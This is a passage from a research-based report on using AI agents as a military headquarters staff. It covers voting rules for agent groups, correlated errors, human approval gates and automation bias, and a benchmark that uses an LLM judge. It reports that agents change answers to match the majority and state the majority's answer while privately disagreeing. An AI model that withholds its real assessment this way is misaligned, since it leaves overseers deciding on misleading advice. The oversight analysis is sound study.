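| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (questions in several steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

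With the small model, two-thirds of voting's advantage over consensus on reasoning tasks comes from the murder mysteries. Kaesberg, whose master's thesis contains the same experiments, advises caution about that result because the small model had trouble following the instructions under the consensus rules. The larger model followed them, and the gap disappeared. On four of the six tests, the larger model also scored higher alone than the average under either voting or consensus rules. The choice between voting and consensus may therefore not be worth weeks of a headquarters' time.

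The reading test is the exception, since voting stayed well ahead on it with both models. Some of its questions have no answer in the text, and the agents are supposed to recognise this. In the small-model runs, voting did better on the answerable questions, while consensus did better on the unanswerable ones, where the stricter consensus rules did best. This is relevant to the port, where the correct reply to "will the bridge carry buses this morning?" may be that nothing on file shows whether it will.

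Approval voting failed because the agents approved nearly everything, leaving 59 percent of the small model's general-knowledge discussions undecided at the five-round limit. The experiment provides little evidence about the difference between a majority and a supermajority. With three agents, two votes are enough under either rule, and the two rules took almost exactly the same number of rounds.

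Kaesberg also tested a judge. After three rounds of discussion, a neutral agent read the final answers and wrote its own. With the large model, the judge scored highest of all the rules on StrategyQA (82.9 percent) and on the murder mysteries (64.2 percent). On difficult mathematics, it scored 19.2 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for the consensus rules and 26.7 percent for the model alone. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) points out that a judge that may only select one of the candidate answers cannot recover when all of them are wrong.

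How the agents worked before the vote also affected accuracy. Kaesberg and colleagues reported that accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points when every agent wrote a first draft before reading anyone else's, and by 7.4 points when the agents could see one another's solutions from the previous round but could not converse. More rounds of discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy, although the results were noisy, and more agents slightly raised it.

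Instructions to be critical did much less, raising accuracy by only 1.1 points. The researchers also asked agents to challenge finished answers. On StrategyQA, agents that saw only the answer challenged it about 70 percent of the time, while those that had also read the discussion did so about 10 percent of the time. The challenges worsened slightly more answers than they improved. The port's challenger would probably be more useful with evidence of its own, such as the date of the bridge image, than with an instruction to disagree.

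These are early results from models released in 2024. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set-up with somewhat newer models. Three agents judged whether articles of the Japanese Civil Code supported a statement. The paper compared ranked voting with a consensus rule that required unanimity, or a supermajority if time ran out.

| Model | Best single-agent method | Voting | Consensus |
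|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 68.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 83.5% | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.0% | 85.2% | 88.6% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that voting suits smaller models, which switch to one another's answers too easily, and consensus suits larger ones, which can correct one another. The pattern is plausible but rests on four models and 264 questions. For the smaller Qwen model, the scores under the two rules differ by only about six questions. The strongest model did best when it answered alone several times and the software took the most common answer. The weakest also did better alone, so only the two models in between gained from working as a team.

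Transcripts from Nguyen and colleagues show why long discussions can do harm. In one case, all three agents gave the right answer in the first round. In the second round, one agent raised a mistaken objection about the wording of the article, the other two accepted it, and all three ended up wrong. The researchers recommend stopping as soon as the agents agree.

Other recent studies found mixed results for debate. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), three rounds of debate raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 60.8–92.2 percent to 66.7–94.2 percent, with most of the gain in the first round. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which gave small models equal budgets, voting without debate was at least as accurate as debate, which took 1.6 times as long. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), a study of debates among models including the GPT-5.6 family, summarises earlier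 research much as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did: on questions with known answers, debate does not consistently beat one well-prompted model or a vote among the same number of separate answers.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of all seven rules on the frontier models of late 2026. For now, the evidence favours having the agents answer separately first, discuss for one round at most, and then decide by a simple count of their answers.

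### Why five agents may be worth fewer than two

The usual argument for counting votes is the *jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, that each agent has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the agents make their mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single agent, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

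If each agent is independently right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4 percent of the time. This is the sum of the probability that all three are right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343) and the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441). A majority of five is right 83.7 percent of the time. But if each agent is right only 40 percent of the time, majority voting lowers accuracy, to 35 percent with three agents and 32 percent with five.

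The agents at the port do not meet the condition of independence. If all five judge the bridge by the same image, they are all right or all wrong, and the majority is right 70 percent of the time, the same as a single agent. In practice, agents share only some of their sources. Suppose all five rely on a common source in 56 percent of cases and work independently in the rest. The majority is then right 76 percent of the time, less often than a majority of three independent agents.

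The 56 percent figure corresponds to an *error correlation* of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means that agents err independently and 1 means that they always fail together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this value in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* for three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

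A standard formula, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), converts such a correlation into an effective number of voters, where *n* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. The three models count as 1.4 independent voters. Five agents with the same correlation would count as 1.5, and no number of them would count as more than 1.8. Hossain and colleagues stress that this measures how much independent information the votes contain and does not predict the majority's accuracy. But majority voting did not improve accuracy much either. The three models' majority was right 93.3 percent of the time on this test and 68 percent of the time on a second test about safety, where the models' individual average was 71 percent.

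Other researchers have found the same problem in different subjects. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives its main finding in its title, and its panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single judge. Weighting the votes by accuracy recovered little of the loss. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The majority was right 84.3 percent of the time and the best single model 90.5 percent. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, so when the majority was wrong, the correct answer was nearly always somewhere in the minority. A person who sees the minority's reasons might be able to identify that answer, which voting cannot do.

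Buying models from several companies may not reduce shared errors much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. By 2026 the effect of accuracy seems to have overtaken that of sharing a developer. Hossain and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation fell to 0.07 when they paired a frontier model with a small open one. However, the open models were much less accurate, and adding five of them to six frontier models raised the accuracy of the majority vote by only 1.5 points on one test and 4 points on the other.

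All these experiments gave the models the same material. A staff can instead give its agents different evidence about the same fact, though the researchers did not test this. At the port, a driver's report, a newer image or the bridge authority's load table could each expose the mistake in file 4471.

The jury theorem also requires a question with a correct answer, such as "Is the bridge open?" Whether twelve more hours at the port are worse for the civilians than a rough ride on the coast road depends partly on how the headquarters values safety, time and comfort. A four-to-one vote on that question is therefore not evidence that the majority is right.

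### When agents see one another's answers

Shared sources are one cause of correlated error. Another is conformity, in which agents change their answers to match those of others. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer, and many repeated it.

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) adapted this experiment for six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model filled a gap in a sentence 100 times to measure how often it chose each word. It then chose between words, first alone and later after reading that all the other participants had picked the word it chose less often.

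All six models moved toward the group. When the group's word was one that the model sometimes produced itself, one other participant raised that word's share by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, Gemini 3.8 Flash moved the most, by 73 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 the least, by 33. Words the model had never produced but that were close in meaning gained 30 points, while words with a very different meaning gained nothing. Adding participants beyond five made little difference.

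This pattern is worrying for a staff because its dangerous mistakes are usually plausible. Agents will reject an absurd plan, such as sending the buses by sea, but one message could spread a false claim like "the bridge is open." However, filling gaps in sentences is very different from planning an evacuation, and a model choosing between two good words loses nothing by adopting the other agents' choice.

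How often agents give in to the majority depends heavily on the model. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share that gave in ranged from 8 percent for a small Qwen model to 90 percent for a Llama model. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), following a worse majority once was enough to erase a group's gain from discussion.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer an explanation for why discussion helps in some studies and hurts in others. Their model of a discussion uses three rates:

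- The withholding rate *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- The internalisation rate *a* is how often such an agent then also gives the majority's answer in a separate query that it believes to be private.
- The net correction rate *γ* measures how much more often visible dissent moves agents from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

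If nearly all agents start out wrong, a correct minority grows only while *c*, the rate at which agents hide their disagreement, is below *γ* / (*γ* + *a*), where *γ* is the correction rate and *a* is the internalisation rate. With a correction rate of 0.6 and an internalisation rate of 0.5, the limit is about 0.55, and the correct view dies out if *c* is higher.

The researchers estimated these rates from the conversations of nine language models. As the theory predicts, discussion helped less the further withholding rose above the limit, on their own task and on two of three existing benchmarks. The result on the third was unclear. The models withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Telling staff agents to work as a close-knit team could therefore make their advice worse.

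Models that reason before answering voiced dissent more often, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence that supported their own choice. Mansuri and colleagues got larger gains from discussion when they switched the reasoning off, but a staff needs that reasoning for everything else. It makes more sense to require each agent to list the evidence against its own preference.

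These findings suggest a procedure in which each agent works from the source material and submits a ranking before it sees any other. The agents then exchange evidence once, including evidence against their own rankings, and vote again without seeing one another's votes. The software keeps both counts, because a vote that moves from three–two to five–zero after discussion differs from five agents agreeing from the start.

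### One answer or several

The staff could give the commander only the winning option, or also include the other options and the reasons for disagreement. Giving only the winner is reasonable because the commander has little time and a majority is usually a better guide than a randomly chosen adviser. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) also note in *More Isn't Always Better*, citing earlier research, that people who sort through conflicting advice themselves rarely do better than a simple average of it.

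Agents can also disagree often when the system is working normally, so a commander who treats every split as a malfunction will distrust it without good reason. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a group of independent advisers appears divided, meaning that at least two are on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, but the group appears divided in 61 percent of cases. Five advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time split three to two in 44 percent of cases.

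But a single answer leaves out the size of the majority, which is informative. The table below assumes five agents, each right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question. The last column also assumes, as before, that all five rely on one source in 56 percent of cases.

| Vote | Chance that the majority is right, agents independent | Chance that the majority is right, source often shared |
|---|---|---|
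| 5–0 | 98.6% | 73.4% |
| 4–1 | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 3–2 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

A three–two majority is no more reliable than one agent, though the commander would see the same "the agents recommend B" after any of these votes. When the agents often share a source, a unanimous vote is barely more reliable than a narrow one. A vote with one dissenter is more reliable than either, because the dissent shows that the agents did not all copy the same source. Real agents share sources in messier ways, so one dissent would seldom be such a clear advantage, but a staff should still be suspicious of agents that hardly ever disagree. Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing how often a group splits with how often independent advisers would, after allowing for easy questions and unequal ability. If the group splits much less often, that suggests the agents are not independent.

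Experiments with people also support showing some dissent. Tsuchiya and Baba had 348 online participants make predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was right 70 percent of the time. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further improvement. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement left people confused. The participants were crowd workers rather than officers, and their wrong guesses had no consequences. Still, the result is evidence against presenting either a lone recommendation or the full transcript of five agents arguing.

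Nguyen and colleagues suggest sending questions with split votes to a human expert. In their tests, unanimous answers were right about 70 percent of the time and split ones 48 percent. They also suggest that unanimous answers could be automated with confidence, which is much harder to accept because about three in ten of those answers were wrong. If all the agents had used the same image, automation would have approved the port's bridge without human review.

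A workable compromise is to treat facts and choices differently. For a factual question, the staff can report one answer with the vote before discussion and the number of separate sources behind it. Sasahara and colleagues keep a minority warning of a serious risk visible even when the system presents a reconciled answer, and a military staff should do the same. If only the challenger says that the bridge may not hold a loaded bus, the staff should keep the warning even if the other four agents vote against it. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a system in which several AI jurors score other agents, similarly preserves disagreement that discussion cannot resolve.

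When choosing between courses of action, the commander should see the options themselves, because the agents' rankings mix estimates with value judgements that the commander should make. At the port, the options would fit on half a page. The coast road comes first on points, six to five to four, but only one agent prefers it. Two agents prefer the bridge because it is faster, and both rely on a single image of unknown date. Two prefer to wait because the journey would be easier on the sick, but their plan fails if the aircraft are late. Another round of voting would not check the bridge, but an officer who reads this summary can send someone to look at it.

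## When must a human decide, and is the human's approval a real check?

The commander at the port will choose the route, but the agents take many smaller steps before and after that choice. They request newer images, reserve buses and send drivers their timings. Officers cannot approve every step, so the protocol must specify which steps need approval, who gives it, and what happens if nobody answers.

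### In the loop and on the loop

A human *in the loop* has to approve an action before the system can take it. A human *on the loop* watches the system act and can stop it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) reports that technology companies, scholars and the White House all use such phrases when they discuss control of AI. The practical difference appears when the human doesn't respond. If the logistics agent tries to reserve 20 buses while the logistics officer is asleep, an on-the-loop system reserves them, but an in-the-loop system waits for approval.

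On-the-loop supervision suits steps that are frequent and easy to undo, such as making a reservation that the officer can cancel in the morning. It does not suit dispatching a bus, which nobody can recall once it is on the bridge. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy group's paper on autonomous weapons, argues that such supervision fails in real operations because machines act faster than people can think. The argument is weaker for an evacuation, where most steps take minutes or hours, but it holds for any action that finishes before the supervisor has read about it.

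A headquarters can change how it supervises a task as it gains experience. At US Army Cyber Command, staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that all work still had a human in the loop (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Each agent has the same work role as a human, and the agent teams check in with the human team daily. Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. The human team cannot read that much work at a daily check-in, so it must be checking a sample or trusting the work unread.

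The board should permit an agent to do a specific task rather than approve it for general use, because a month of counting buses reliably doesn't show that an agent can choose a road. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) warns of "intention creep", in which users apply a system to something its reviewers never considered. Its example is Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video and became one for targeting.

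### Gates for the port

An approval gate takes time and attention, so it belongs where a mistake would be serious, hard to undo or harmful to people outside the headquarters. The approver should be the most junior person who has authority over the resources the action uses and knows enough to judge it. Sending everything to the commander weakens the check, because a commander who has approved 30 bus reservations since midnight will read the route recommendation less carefully.

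| Step | Who decides | Goes higher if | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a newer image | No gate; the agents act and log it | The request would send someone into danger | The agents proceed |
| Reserve buses | Logistics officer (captain), on the loop | The buses belong to a hospital | The reservation lapses after two hours |
| Accept the assumptions from mission analysis | Chief planner (major), in the loop | A critical assumption rests on one source or an undated one | Planning continues with the assumption marked "unconfirmed" |
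| Lift a legal suspension | Legal adviser, in the loop | The adviser is unsure | The option stays suspended |
| Choose the route and issue the order | Commander (colonel) or a named deputy, in the loop | The danger exceeds what higher headquarters has accepted | No convoy leaves, and the aircraft stay booked |
| Change the route after departure | Convoy commander (captain), in the loop | The change falls outside the commander's order | The convoy waits at the last safe halt |

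The third column depends on triggers that software can detect. The better triggers are those it can check without asking the agent, such as a missing date or a conclusion with only one source. Disagreement among the agents is less useful because independent agents disagree often, and officers who must review every case will soon start approving them without checking. Neither disagreement nor low confidence would catch the shared image of the bridge, since agents that all trust the image would agree and report no doubt.

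New facts should reopen an approval. If the chief planner accepted the bridge at 05:00 and a driver reports soft ground at 06:00, the earlier approval no longer covers the plan. An unfamiliar setting is another reason to refer a decision to a person. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that learned to spot flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston but might not be able to do so in Germany, and notes that operators can't always tell when performance has dropped. It also points out that more data cannot remove some uncertainty, such as what an opponent will do next. Such questions should go to a person instead of back to the agents for more analysis.

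Legal doubts go to a human because humans bear the legal duty. Assaad and Dorsey stress that commanders remain responsible under the law of armed conflict whatever technology they use, and that people must keep the authority to question or override the system when time is short.

The last column of the table matters most when things go wrong. Waiting can also hurt people, so a missed deadline can't always count as a refusal, even though that would be the simplest rule. If fighting is moving toward the port, civilians who stay there because no one has signed may be in more danger than on either road. The commander therefore has to choose the default for each gate beforehand and name a deputy who can act.

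A commander can also make some decisions early. In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Eric Wesley, a retired Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, respond to a pending House bill on autonomous weapons. They argue that the most important judgement may come well before the final second, with the commander setting the area, time limit, required confidence and conditions for aborting. An operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to confirm the system's conclusion may, they say, only be performing "a ritual". They would still require more direct human review as the risk to people rises.

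At the port, the commander could approve route B with a branch for a closed bridge. The buses would then take the coast road if someone had reported it clear within the past hour, and otherwise halt. This settles part of the dispute between Nichols, who would let agents redirect the buses, and Annett and Giordano, who would make the buses wait for an officer, because a human has made the decision in advance. The branch only covers a closure that someone anticipated, so the buses would also halt for anything unforeseen.

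### Two exercises at the Army War College

Even a well-placed approval step is useless if the person approves whatever they are given. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 that show how this can happen among trained officers.

On 18 July, a team on a course for theatre army staffs played a wargame set in the Pacific using Scale AI's Donovan platform, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers had discouraged the team from using the model at the outset, and the players turned to it as soon as the rules allowed. Its first plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. Thirty minutes into play, the team realised the plan was flawed, yet one player still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the plan anchored the team's thinking, delayed the necessary changes and nearly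 made it lose the game.

The player deferred to the machine even after the flaw was known, so more information at the approval step might not have helped. The players did find the flaw themselves, though, so they acted as a slow check on the machine.

The exercise on 1 July failed in another way. New Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they did not simply copy it. But neither they nor the model mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed the omission and said students had been leaving Taiwan out since it faded from the news. Omissions are much harder for an approver to notice than errors on the page, especially if the approver would have left out the same thing.

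Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative models are by nature unable to reason about situations without precedent. One exercise with a model from 2024 is weak evidence for so broad a claim, particularly as the students missed Taiwan too. They call the evidence from both games "anecdotal and experiential" and report no comparison with an unaided team.

### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Human approval can fail as a check because the person trusts the machine too much or too little. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents and killed three crew members. Wesley and Poynton list operators' trust in the system among several causes. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification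 of it. Psychologists call the habit of rejecting good machine advice *algorithm aversion*.

Kahn and colleagues tested for both habits in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

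In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 percent of the trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for factors such as skill at the task and knowledge of AI. The cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was a machine or a human made little difference to them.

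The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that aversion is far more common than automation bias. The 45 percent figure is doubtful because it seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, which is about the total number of easier trials with AI advice that the design would produce (236 cadets, five rounds, four of nine conditions).

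Two limits matter more for a staff. The experiment could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The port case involves this kind of error, because no agent warns anyone that the image is old. The experiment also cannot show that military training made the difference. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77 percent right during practice against 52 percent for the public. The researchers adjusted for this, but the groups differed in other ways and answered three years apart.

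The largest military study found the opposite of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than from human intelligence officers, especially when many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky criticizes legal scholars for often assuming a "rubber stamp" without evidence, but cautions that this is one study with clear limitations. Greater reluctance also doesn't establish greater accuracy, since an officer who rejects more of the system's recommendations does not necessarily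 reject the wrong ones.

For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets in Australia short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them whether to shoot. Some films carried labels that imitated image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference. With so small a sample, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and the researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong. The cadets could also see for themselves whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera, whereas the commander at the port can't see the bridge.

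These studies are evidence against the idea that soldiers accept whatever a computer tells them. They are much weaker evidence about approving a plan, where the recommendation arrives after hours of work by others and the approver has no picture to compare it with. They also tested individuals outside the pressures of an organisation. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* recounts press accounts from Gaza of people approving targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reporting was probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. They add that staff could make errors even if no individual were biased, if procedures required them to trust a system more than was justified.

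### What an approval button shows

In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists witnesses mostly from human rights groups and research institutes. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported. She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

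The commission opened with a case in which a soldier had all three. In Kirkuk in 2004, Army squad leader Nick Ellison came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and ordered the squad to hold fire, and the men turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

American policy does not clearly require a human's approval to be a real check. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define judgement, so an operator who merely scans a recommendation before authorising it could comply, according to ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*.

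Mysyshyn's testimony presented an argument rather than measurements, but it gives a headquarters conditions to check. At the port, the commander has enough information if the screen shows where the road report came from and when the picture was taken. The commander has enough time if an officer can telephone the bridge authority before the deadline. The ability to challenge the plan is harder for an outsider to judge, because it depends on whether a major who sends the plan back at 05:30 will be penalized for it at the next promotion board.

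Military leaders reply that AI gives trained commanders better information sooner and leaves the decision with them. During the war with Iran, Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI tools let commanders pick out the relevant information and decide faster than the enemy can react, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to the Czech site natoaktual.cz. In DVIDS's *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority* (2026), Maj. Gen. John Cogbill of the 11th Airborne Division called AI a great tool that cannot take over a commander's responsibility or acceptance of risk. At the hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment noted that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, which is what the port needs.

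The best numbers on this side come from DASH-3, a US Air Force experiment in September 2025. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of those from the best tool were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable. Col. John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, cautioned in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately put the human participants under stress and outside their usual training, and that the company behind the best tool had reworked all the briefing data so that its software could read them.

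DASH-3 shows that software can draft good options quickly. It compared machines with people, but did not test whether a commander chooses better with a machine's help. It could still support the optimists' case, because a staff that saves 18 minutes on drafting can spend them checking the bridge. But if the headquarters chooses a faster tempo and uses those minutes to issue the order sooner, the commander gets information faster without getting more time to judge it.

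### Making approval mean something

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they consult the machine. A complete human plan would take most of the time that agents save, but a commander could spend five minutes writing down a preferred route, the assumption it depends on and what would change the choice. The commander could then compare the agents' recommendation with these notes. Participants in the West Point experiment also answered before they saw any advice, but no group saw the advice first, so the results can't show how much answering first protected them. The Taiwan exercise suggests that comparing the human's draft with the machine's won't reveal anything that both omit.

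Many approval forms ask for a reason only when the officer rejects a proposal, which makes approving easier. A headquarters should ask for a reason either way, and should word the question so that the officer has to check the file to answer it. "When was the newest picture of the bridge taken?" is better than "Why do you concur?", which invites a stock phrase. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A fluent paragraph from the operations agent about the advantages of the inland road may therefore do harm, while having the officer look up the date of file 4471 would help.

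If the agents send an officer 30 items an hour and each takes four minutes to review, the officer has two hours of reading to do every hour. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes the same problem in Ukraine, where safeguards can remain formally in place while the number of targets exceeds what any operator can review. Requiring a minimum time on the screen does not solve this, because reviewers can leave a window open while they do something else. The headquarters has to add reviewers, remove approval gates from minor steps or slow the agents down. It should also record review times and overrides so that someone can see when a gate has become a formality.

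Training can help beforehand. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners make the models fail in exercises, so that they have seen it happen. They also recommend that a staff stop and work without the machine whenever the staff no longer understands its own plan, which also shows the headquarters whether it can still work that way.

These measures don't show how good a particular gate is, and neither does the number of rejections. Suppose that 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. An officer who rejects 10 at random will, on average, stop one bad recommendation and throw out nine good ones. A careful officer with the same 10 percent override rate might stop seven bad ones and throw out three good ones.

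Planting errors in a rehearsal can show whether an officer's approval is a real check. The exercise staff would put known mistakes into some of the recommendations, such as sending a loaded bus over a bridge that can't hold it or relying on a road report based on last year's picture. They would then count how many mistakes the officer catches and how many sound recommendations the officer rejects. The West Point experiment used a similar method. Planted errors may also keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers may therefore get worse at checking agents as the agents improve.

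Errors should be planted only in exercises, because one planted in a live operation could end up in a real order. If the errors are all of one kind, officers will learn to find that kind and little else, so some should be omissions, such as a plan that leaves out the hospital. Measuring an officer's catch rate also takes many trials. An officer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent, and a headquarters that wants a more precise estimate will have to run more rehearsals or pool the results of several officers.

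## How well do AI agents do staff work in tests?

The number of errors an officer has to catch at a decision gate depends on the quality of the agents' work. The best published evidence on quality comes from a test of mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem. Most other tests focus on speed and give far less detail about the faster staff's errors.

### Ten invented crises

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on ten invented crises set in real countries. For each crisis, planning experts wrote a packet of ten to twelve documents like those a staff would receive: the order from higher headquarters, intelligence reports, lists of forces, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. The longest packet is about 243,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures contradict each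 other, and a good brief should point out both.

In the Gulf Guardian scenario, Russia and China veto a UN resolution, and the US president then declares a no-fly zone off Cuba to protect civilians. Higher headquarters also wants regime change planned but not carried out. A good brief keeps the regime change plans separate from the no-fly zone, because mixing them would support the accusation that protecting civilians is a pretext for invasion.

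Each model received a whole packet in one prompt and wrote a brief under twelve headings. The software discarded everything after the first 3,000 words.

A crisis like this has no single correct analysis, so the researchers did not compare the briefs with a model answer. Instead, experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail items. Of these, 400 concern something that one document states outright, 406 require combining several facts, and 451 are judgements that no document states. Most items are requirements, worth 9, 5 or 2 points depending on their importance. The other 157 describe specific wrong moves, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and cost a brief 5 or 9 points each. The score is

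*S* = (*E* − *P*) / *T*

where *E* is the points for the requirements that the brief meets, *P* is the penalty points for its wrong moves, and *T* is the total available for all requirements. A perfect brief scores 1. A brief that meets no requirement and makes no listed mistake scores 0, and the score can fall below zero.

A small rubric of this kind for the port might give a brief 9 points for saying that the commander must know before departure whether the bridge can carry loaded buses, 5 for noting that some patients need ambulances, and 2 for mentioning that the coast road floods at high tide. A brief would lose 9 points for stating as fact that the bridge is open, based on an undated picture. A brief that covers the patients and the tide but omits the question about the bridge scores 7/16, or 0.44. If it also says that the bridge is open, it scores (7 − 9)/16, or −0.13.

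### A language model as the grader

The briefs required about 130,000 verdicts, so a language model, GPT-5.6, graded them. It received each brief and the rubric but not the packet, and it had to give evidence and a reason for every item it marked as failed.

To check this judge, four qualified military planners graded 190 items from ten of the briefs. They split two to two on 26 of them. On the other 164, the judge agreed with the majority 78 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.54 between the judge and the majority, and 0.43 on average between two planners. This comparison favors the judge, because a majority's grades are more consistent than any one planner's. The average kappa between the judge and each individual planner was 0.40.

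The judge therefore grades about as consistently as a fifth planner would. But the planners agreed only moderately with each other, so any single verdict is open to dispute and the totals are more useful. Judges from two other companies were more lenient but ranked the models in almost the same order.

The judge is least reliable on wrong moves. According to the published shares, it found 19 among 42 sampled items, while the majority of the planners found 7. Confusing instructions may explain some of the gap, since "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present. The researchers later corrected the wording of 13 of them. The format may also inflate the judge's count. The judge listed only failed items, so if it left out a mistake that a brief had avoided, the software counted the mistake as made.

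### What the models left out

Muse Spark 1.3 did best, with 62 percent of the items right and a weighted score of 0.57. Grok 4.6 got 58 percent right, Claude Opus 5 got 56 percent, and Gemma 4 31B came last with 38 percent. The test covered only ten crises, which is too few to distinguish between models ranked next to each other.

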